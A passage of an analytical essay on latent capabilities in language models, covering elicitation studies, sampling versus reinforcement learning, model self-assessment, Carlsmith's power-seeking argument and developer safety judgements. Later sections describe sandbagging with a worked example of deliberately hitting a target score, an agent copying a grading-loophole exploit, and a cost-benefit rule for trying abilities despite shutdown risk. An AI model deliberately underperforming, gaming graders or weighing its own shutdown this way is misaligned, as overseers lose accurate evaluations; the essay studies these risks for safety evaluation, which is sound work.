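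A single example can be enough when the model mainly needs to be shown which task to do. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example shows which kind of answer is wanted, and a model that can already add needs nothing more. If the training answers are random, the measure comes out near zero however long the training lasts, because those answers don't help with new questions.

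The measure depends on the training method as well as the model, so a different learning rate can give a different figure. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may use its first few examples to learn a format, such as beginning with "The answer is". They recommend scoring only the answer, because otherwise a change of format could look like a new capability.

The experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggest that much of fine-tuning draws out abilities the model already has. In these experiments, only a small number of randomly chosen parameters were trained. Training between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and types of task.

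The storage capacity of those parameters puts a rough limit on how much the model could have learned from training them. If each stores 16 bits, then 100 of them hold 1,600 bits, enough for about 200 letters of text. That is too little for a course in mathematics, so most of what the model then shows must have been there already. Ten thousand parameters hold 160,000 bits, enough for 8,000 codes like Ruth's, so at that size the training might have supplied some facts. Format may also explain part of the gap.

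*Bits That Count* applies excess description length to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and complex reasoning. Models that already had the relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude less information to reach similar performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to produce a large part of the performance the model could achieve. Controlled experiments linked the difference to prior knowledge, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because some tasks are quicker to learn.

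*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level at mathematical reasoning, translation or following instructions. After only the initial training on large amounts of text, models sometimes needed a program of just a few kilobytes to perform strongly. Often, though, they needed megabytes or gigabytes at that stage, and less than a kilobyte after further training. A gigabyte holds the text of about a thousand long novels. If a model needs that much help, it is hard to say that it already had the capability.

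Some behaviours may also be easy for any model to learn, so a model that learns one quickly could be mistaken for one with a hidden capability. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) therefore compares the suspect model with controls, which are models of similar size that researchers believe lack the behaviour. The method trains a random fraction of each model's parameters for 100 steps, scores the behaviour every ten steps, and divides each score by the score from training all the parameters. If the suspect model learns the behaviour with fewer trained parameters than the controls need, it probably had some of the capability already. The comparison is unreliable if the controls have the behaviour too.

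### One right answer among 256

Repeated attempts can also reveal more of what a model can do. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

A model with an average score of 1% won't necessarily solve more problems when given 256 attempts at each, because it might always solve the same one problem in a hundred and never solve the others.

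Even if one of the 256 answers is right, someone has to find it. This is easy when the answers can be checked, as when a programmer runs each program against a set of tests. Without a checker, the user is like the agent with the face-down cards, who knows that the queen is there but not where. If she picks an answer at random, her chance of being right is back to 1%. Taking the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives one wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one 1% of the time, the most common answer will almost always be wrong.

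Mathematical proofs can be hard to check, even for experts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes its model's attempts at ten research problems, which the company shared in February. OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

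A model that solves a problem 1% of the time can't solve it reliably on its own, but with a reliable checker and 256 attempts, the two together succeed about nine times in ten. How much of the credit belongs to the checker depends on how much information it has to supply. Picking one answer out of 256 conveys at most eight bits, so nearly all of a long proof must have come from the model. If the checker instead waited for UNIFORM to produce the same proof, the checker would supply all of it.

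The standard of reliability should also depend on the capability. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a model's success in even one situation may be cause for concern. By contrast, someone who wants help with homework needs a model that is usually right.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Many recent models became good at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This improves scores. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

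They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right, with *k* as high as 1,024 on some tests. In one experiment, they used several algorithms to train the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 new problems of the same kind and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

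| Model | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |

Two of the algorithms, GRPO and Reinforce++, more than doubled the score for a single attempt but made little difference when the model had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and that it often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. Longer training with GRPO reduced the number of problems solved in 256 attempts, but Reinforce++ slightly increased it.

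Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard questions from a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. The result was similar on a sample of programming problems, except that the trained model solved one that the original didn't.

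They acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. They reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible and 10^470 are not. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how many attempts are allowed, as Ruth's power to search for the code does.

Distillation, which means training a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than the original, however many attempts the models were given. We should expect this, because distillation gives the model more information. A reward for a right answer shows only which of the model's own attempts worked, whereas a stronger model's reasoning can contain steps that it would almost never have written.

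None of this settles whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. If solving a problem once in 256 attempts counts as being able to solve it, reinforcement learning mostly doesn't. If ability requires reliability, a model that goes from solving a problem 5% of the time to 90% of the time seems to have gained one. But on Harding and Sharadin's account, the original model already had the ability if some other sampling procedure would have made it equally reliable.

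Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for such a procedure. Their method uses only the model's own probabilities, with no further training and no checker. It favours complete answers that have a high probability under the model, instead of favouring likely tokens one at a time.

An example adapted from Karan and Du shows how sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from sharpening each step. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete answer, with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three, each with probability 0.2. Lowering a model's "temperature", the usual way to make it stick to likely choices, sharpens each step separately. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so B becomes even more likely. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives 0.16 for the one that begins with A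 and 0.04 for each of the others, or 0.12 in total, so A becomes the more likely opening. Karan and Du suggest that sharpening complete answers helps with reasoning because it avoids openings that look promising but lead only to unlikely answers.

Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible answer, so the procedure approximates. It writes a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or rejects the new version depending largely on the probability the model assigns to each whole version, and it repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly with a single final answer.

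| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Better sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. The full method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but about three quarters of the gain on MATH500 came from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. Because nobody told the model which of its answers were right, these results are better evidence of latent capability than one correct answer among 256 attempts.

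These results may not carry over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the same sampling method on a newer small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, the method scored 13.75%, against 13.33% for always picking the most likely next token. On 90 older AIME problems, it scored 10%, against 11.11%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The test sets are small, and one problem out of 30 is worth more than three percentage points, but the scores give no sign of a large hidden ability that better sampling would release.

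The paper's thesis is that reinforcement learning adds a few decisions that the original model would not make. This may be closer to Yue and colleagues' view than it sounds. Suppose a solution depends on five decisions and the original model makes each of them correctly a quarter of the time. It will get all five right about once in 1,024 attempts. Training that corrected those five decisions would seem to add a new ability if each model were allowed one attempt, but not if each were allowed several thousand.

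Researchers still disagree about how far this goes. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, refers to growing evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates on reasoning the model already considers likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what it could do before. The order of problems could plausibly matter because a model that never solves a problem never gets a reward to learn from. Training on easier problems first might get it to the point where it sometimes succeeds. In that case, a model could gradually acquire a new ability even if each step only reinforced something it could already do.

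### Four thousand open problems

These experiments mostly used small models and problems with known answers. In 2026, much stronger models began solving previously unsolved problems. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten questions that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000.

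A much larger release followed on October 6. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that an unreleased model had produced solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

The statement of an open problem doesn't contain its proof, and a mathematician who sends only a single prompt can't guide the model by commenting on its attempts. So the model mostly worked out the proofs using what it had learned in training, rather than getting them from the prompts. Just before someone entered a problem that the model went on to solve, it was already true that entering it would lead to a solution. In that sense, the model had the capability before anyone asked, just as Dotty could leave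 her room before she tried the handle.

Prompts can still matter a lot. Scientific American reports that the prompt OpenAI released for one successful proof contained some quirky tricks for coaxing the model. If the tricks would work equally well on other problems, they are similar to the instruction to reason in steps. A prompt that named the right method for that problem would have supplied part of the solution.

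The proof followed and combined methods that people had already tried. According to Scientific American, the proofs of some conjectures that AI models have settled were "always within reach". The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Some of the results therefore came more from finding an accessible proof than from overcoming great difficulty, although most of the people who had worked on these problems hadn't found one.

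The model may have worked out the proofs when prompted rather than retrieving them from its parameters, just as a person can multiply 4,816 by 2,973 on paper without having the product stored in her head. A single prompt can also start a very long calculation, so the use of only one prompt is little evidence of how much computation the model used. The results also don't show that earlier models had the same capability, since this one may have gained it in training shortly before the tests.

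The results also don't show that the model can reliably solve open problems. It made progress on about 9% of them, and some of that progress was partial. When the model solved a problem, the result alone doesn't show whether it would do so nine times in ten or got lucky. Failure on the other 3,600 or so is also weak evidence that the model couldn't solve them. If it had a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt, it would fail on nearly all of them with one attempt each but solve most of them with 256.

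More attempts would help only if someone could recognise the successes. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Those checks are quick and their results are certain. The rest need human readers, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

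## Do AI models know what they can do, and does undiscovered capability give them power?

OpenAI ran its model on the 4,000 open problems and found out from the results which ones the model could solve. If the model could have predicted its own successes, the company could have skipped most of the problems it failed to solve.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models make such predictions. Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They told each model not to solve the task yet, warned it that failing after predicting success would have very bad consequences, and asked it to estimate its chance of succeeding in one attempt. The model attempted the task separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons before it replies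 could solve the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. We can measure this by pairing a task the model solved with one it failed and checking how often it had given the solved task a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 50%. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

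A model can be badly overconfident and still distinguish perfectly between the tasks it will solve and those it will fail. For example, it might estimate a 95% chance of success on every task it will solve and 85% on every task it will fail. If it solves half of them, its average estimate is 40 percentage points too high, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use the estimates to pick out exactly the tasks it will solve.

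In a second experiment, the models worked as paid contractors. Each model saw nine programming jobs in turn, estimated its chance of success at each, and accepted or declined. A correct program earned a dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, adjusting the tasks slightly for two models released later. The 512 sequences covered every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable jobs, so half of the jobs overall were solvable. A model that accepted every job would break even on average, and one that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered.

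GPT 4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine jobs, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and it made money. It had become more selective without getting better at telling which jobs would go well. Being more selective is profitable if the jobs with the highest estimates are more likely than the others to go well.

All the models chose fairly sensibly given their own estimates. Each accepted jobs when its estimate was above a rough cut-off, so its bad decisions came mostly from bad estimates. A model's estimates also predict what it does next, which is some reason to treat them as beliefs or something close to beliefs.

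The third experiment used 499 longer tasks. Ten models tried to fix faults in real software, using up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to become more accurate as the models got to know each task, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others.

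The newest of these models, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in a somewhat later group that included Gemini 3.1. They gave each model 490 mathematics questions and asked it to decide, before answering, whether to solve each question itself or delegate it. Every model chose to solve more questions than it got right.

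*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, none newer than August 2025, with 36 people. On self-awareness, the median model scored well below even the weakest group of people. But the comparison favours the people, because Li and colleagues credited them all with 100% on one test, recognising one's own writing, without giving it to them. They had dropped it from the human study because three people in a pilot found it very easy.

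### What an average can hide

An overconfident model may still underestimate itself on particular tasks. Suppose it predicts that it can do 70 out of 100 tasks but can do only 50. Those 50 could include 5 that it predicted it couldn't do, in which case it would be wrong about 25 of the 70.

For example, Yang and colleagues trained several small models to make better choices between solving and delegating. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. A version of Qwen3-4B that had learned from a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%. These rates nearly match, but only 79.0% of its individual choices were right. If we treat a choice to delegate as a belief that the model can't solve the question, we can work out the whole table from these three figures.

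| | Believes it can | Believes it can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Can** | 71.6% (recognised ability) | 10.2% (unrecognised ability) |
| **Can't** | 10.8% (overconfidence) | 7.4% (recognised limit) |

This model delegated about one in eight of the questions it could solve. It could have solved more than half of all the questions it delegated.

The 10.2% is probably too high as a count of unrecognised abilities. A model may delegate a question without judging itself unable to answer it, just as a person may hand a job they could do to a more skilled colleague. The test of solvability is also generous. If a model gets a question right in a fifth of its attempts, the question has about a two-in-three chance of counting as solvable.

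Training also seems to have created most of these doubts. Before training, the Qwen3 models chose to solve nearly every question. Unrecognised abilities can only be among the tasks a model classes as beyond its ability, so the models had hardly any on this test before training.

The pattern is different for requests that a model is supposed to refuse. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them dangerous or criminal, and then made the same requests in separate sessions. For nearly every model, most of the wrong predictions were about requests it said it wouldn't answer but then did. The test concerns what a model will do, which is not quite the same as what it can do, and each model judged whether its own response counted as an answer. Still, someone who relied on such a model's predictions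 about itself would think it safer than it was.

To count a model's unrecognised abilities properly, researchers would have to ask it whether it can do each task, then have it attempt them all, including the ones it says it can't do. They would need many attempts at each task with different prompts, since one failure doesn't show that the task is beyond the model. They would also have to work out whether "I can't" is a prediction or a polite refusal.

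Barkan and colleagues have a model's estimate of its chance of success and the actual result for each of their 1,140 tasks, so they could count the tasks a model solved after giving itself less than a 50% chance, but that number can't be worked out from the averages they report. Li and colleagues asked models whether they could answer each of 453 very hard questions, but their score is only the share of self-assessments that were correct, so a score of 60% doesn't show whether a model's mistakes came from overestimating or underestimating its ability.

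The contract experiment is weak evidence that models fail to recognise some of their abilities. A model that accepts half of the jobs and earns less than 50 cents a job on average must be declining some that it could do. If it earned 20 cents a job, for example, it would be wrongly declining 15% of all the jobs it saw. But the models were averse to risk, so they may have declined jobs even when they estimated that they would probably succeed.

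None of these studies covers abilities that the model has never considered. The researchers named every task, so the model considered each one as soon as they asked about it. The table has no case like that of the traveller who never thought of the television socket.

### Where a model's view of itself comes from

Yang and colleagues tested whether their trained models predicted their own successes just by knowing which problems are generally hard. On 722 programming problems, the models' choices followed their own success rates much more closely than they followed an unrelated model's, so the models had learned something about themselves in particular.

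When Yang and colleagues rewarded a model for each correct choice, it became better at judging its own ability and solved as many problems as before. But when they trained it to output only the right label, "solve" or "delegate", it often lost much of its ability to solve problems. On average, models trained this way kept about a third of their accuracy in mathematics and a fifth in science. If such a model outputs "delegate", the label may be correct only because the training removed its ability to solve the problem.

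A model may also describe itself correctly without examining itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model can accurately call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned to say so in training. One of his requirements for an introspective report is that it would have been different if the model's internal state had been different. To test for this, he added the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's internal processing and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

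Lindsey also notes that models sometimes deny having knowledge that they have. A model may have learned such a denial in training. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that it can't search the web and later connects it to a search engine. The model might still say that it can't, just as Dotty might still believe her door was locked after someone had unlocked it without her knowing.

### Whose undiscovered power?

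If a model can do something that it would deny being able to do, the model, its users and its developer may each lack a different piece of knowledge. Describing the ability as a power the model hasn't discovered may therefore be too simple.

Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in some banking software, but only if the prompt describes the software in an unusual way. Nobody has tried that description. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model has the capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" with that description. In an ordinary chat, though, the user writes the prompt, so the user would have to supply the description. The model's capability is then more like the fragility of a glass than like Dotty's ability to leave her room. Harding and Sharadin call models "non-agents" for convenience, but their account doesn't depend on whether that is right.

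This matters more if the model works alone for hours and writes notes that it will read later. It could write the unusual description in its notes and then find the flaw. So it has the causal ability to do so, but it lacks the epistemic ability because it doesn't know what to write.

Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. They say that even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers might be able to do so with its help. The programmers might supply what the model lacks, for instance, by testing each piece of code and sending back the errors. In the banking case, the model has the capability, but a user who doesn't know the right description can't deliberately use it. She is like Ruth with the phone, except that she may not know there is anything to unlock.

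One user's ignorance gives little protection when there are many users. If one conversation in ten million happens to contain the right description, and people have a billion conversations with the model every week, the model will find the flaw about a hundred times a week. Users who understand what they are looking at can then repeat it at will and tell other people how.

The developer has reason to care too, because it can't warn the bank or train the model to refuse until it knows about the capability. Anthropic was in this position with HAWK before it paid for the search.

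A model can have a power nobody has discovered if having a power means only that some action available to it would produce the result. A developer deciding whether to release the model should use this definition, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the model might try to do.

### Carlsmith's argument

What a model might set out to do is central to a well-known argument about the dangers of AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses "power" more narrowly than it has been used here, for the kind of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different goals. His argument has six steps, all of them about what will happen by 2070:

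1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage.
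5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

A system has advanced capabilities, in his sense, if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. It is strategically aware if it plans using a fairly accurate picture of what would follow from gaining and keeping power. It should be able to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its picture of the world covers only the board.

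Strategic awareness in this sense doesn't require a system to know its own abilities. A system might understand what it would gain by controlling a server but wrongly believe that it couldn't break in. A planner picks actions by predicting their results, so it would reject any plan that depended on breaking in. The first three steps of the argument could be true of this system, but the fourth would fail for its ability to break in, because the system would never try to use it.

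This doesn't help much if the system knows about other abilities that would do just as well, because it needs only one plan that works. The abilities in Carlsmith's first step are also hard to overlook. If a system visibly outperforms the best human hackers, people will be paying to use it for hacking, and it will have plenty of evidence that it can hack.

An overconfident system will try things that it can't do, and it may be caught. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so a model that can predict its own failures is more useful to an attacker. An overconfident system might seek power more often than an accurate one but gain less of it, so the argument would be more likely to fail at the fifth step. The system could still damage servers in its attempts.

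A capability can also cause harm when the system isn't seeking power. A user can misuse it, or the model can discover it by accident during an ordinary task. Carlsmith thinks such harm is easier to contain, because a system that isn't seeking power won't resist when people try to stop it.

### How ignorance ends

Relying on a model's ignorance of its own abilities would be risky, because that ignorance may not last long. The model could discover an ability by trying, someone could tell it, or it could copy another agent.

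Trying makes sense when failure is cheap. Suppose an agent thinks it has a probability *p* of succeeding, and that success would gain it *G* while failure would cost it *C*. It does better on average by trying if

*p* > C / (G + C)

If a model gains 100 from success and loses 1 from failure, it should try anything it thinks has more than about a 1% chance of working. If it would also lose 100 from failure, perhaps because its operators would shut it down, it should try only what it thinks has more than a 50% chance. So a model that can retry without penalty in a test environment will tend to discover its abilities, while a model that expects to be caught may not discover them.

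Experience corrects overconfidence more easily than it corrects doubt. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, a model learned whether it could do a job only if it accepted the job. Nine jobs were enough to make some models more cautious, but a model that declined jobs out of excessive caution could not discover its mistake. Similarly, Dotty will never discover that the door is unlocked if she doesn't touch the handle.

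Being told can be much quicker. If a model wrongly believes that it can't do something, a user may only have to say that it can. If the difficulty is more like Ruth's, the user also has to supply the method. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a prompt that works for one should work for the rest, and one person's discovery can spread as fast as people can paste text. But a model whose parameters stay fixed loses what it learned when a conversation ends, unless someone has saved it in notes, instructions or new training data.

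Copying is harder to interpret. Suppose an AI agent never cheats when it works alone, but then sees a teammate get full marks by exploiting a loophole in the grading, and does the same. It could have cheated all along, so it is unclear what it learned from its teammate.

The agent may have learned that the option existed, as the traveller would if he saw another guest charging a phone from the television. Or it may have already known about the loophole and learned that nobody minded. It may also have copied its teammate without drawing any conclusion about what is possible or allowed. Only an agent that had been unaware of the loophole would have discovered an ability.

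An experiment could show whether such agents were unaware of the loophole or knew about it but thought they weren't allowed to use it. One group of agents would read a neutral description of the loophole and a clear statement that using it is forbidden. Another group would be told that the graders tolerate shortcuts, but not what the shortcuts are. If the first group cheated much more than agents working alone, the agents working alone had probably been unaware of the loophole. If only the second group cheated much more, the agents working alone had probably known about it and held back.

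For someone running a large team of agents, the explanation may matter less than the speed. If one agent in a thousand finds a loophole and the others learn it from its messages, testing agents one at a time will give a very misleading picture of what the team will do.

### Safe because it isn't able

A developer might judge a model safe to release mainly because it can't do much harm, rather than because of its aims or the safeguards around it. An unnoticed capability could make that judgement wrong. But good safeguards might still work against such a capability, and a model with good aims might not misuse it.

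A developer that relies on the model being unable to cause a harm needs to be fairly sure that no action available to the model would cause it. Showing that neither the model nor its developer knows of such an action isn't enough.

Failed tests provide only limited support for that conclusion. If a model fails at something 300 times in a row, we can be about 95% confident that it would succeed less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. But a model with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 would still succeed about ten times if it made a million attempts after release. The tests also provide little evidence about prompts and tools that nobody tried.

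Harding and Sharadin point out that most capabilities have no standard test, and that some may never have a good one. The latter include capabilities that most people lack, such as making new scientific discoveries, and ones that would be dangerous to test for, such as designing new pathogens. These are among the capabilities that safety reviewers would most want to rule out.

It also matters whether the model knows about a capability. If neither the model nor the developer has noticed it, the model won't plan to use it until something reveals it, and the developer has a chance to find it first. If the model knows and the developer doesn't, the model could deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer would then conclude that the model was weak, though the model could still use the capability later.

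Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence makes sandbagging harder. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a test, thinks it can answer 80%, and wants to score 50% to avoid attention. Out of every 100 questions, it chooses 50 of the 80 it thinks it can answer and gives its best answers to those. It can actually answer only three quarters of them, so it scores about 37.5%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for testers to notice.

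That protection would disappear if models learned to predict their own successes, and Yang and colleagues have shown that training can make small models much better at this. The same training could help an honest model know when to ask for help. A developer that uses it should probably no longer rely on its models to misjudge their abilities.
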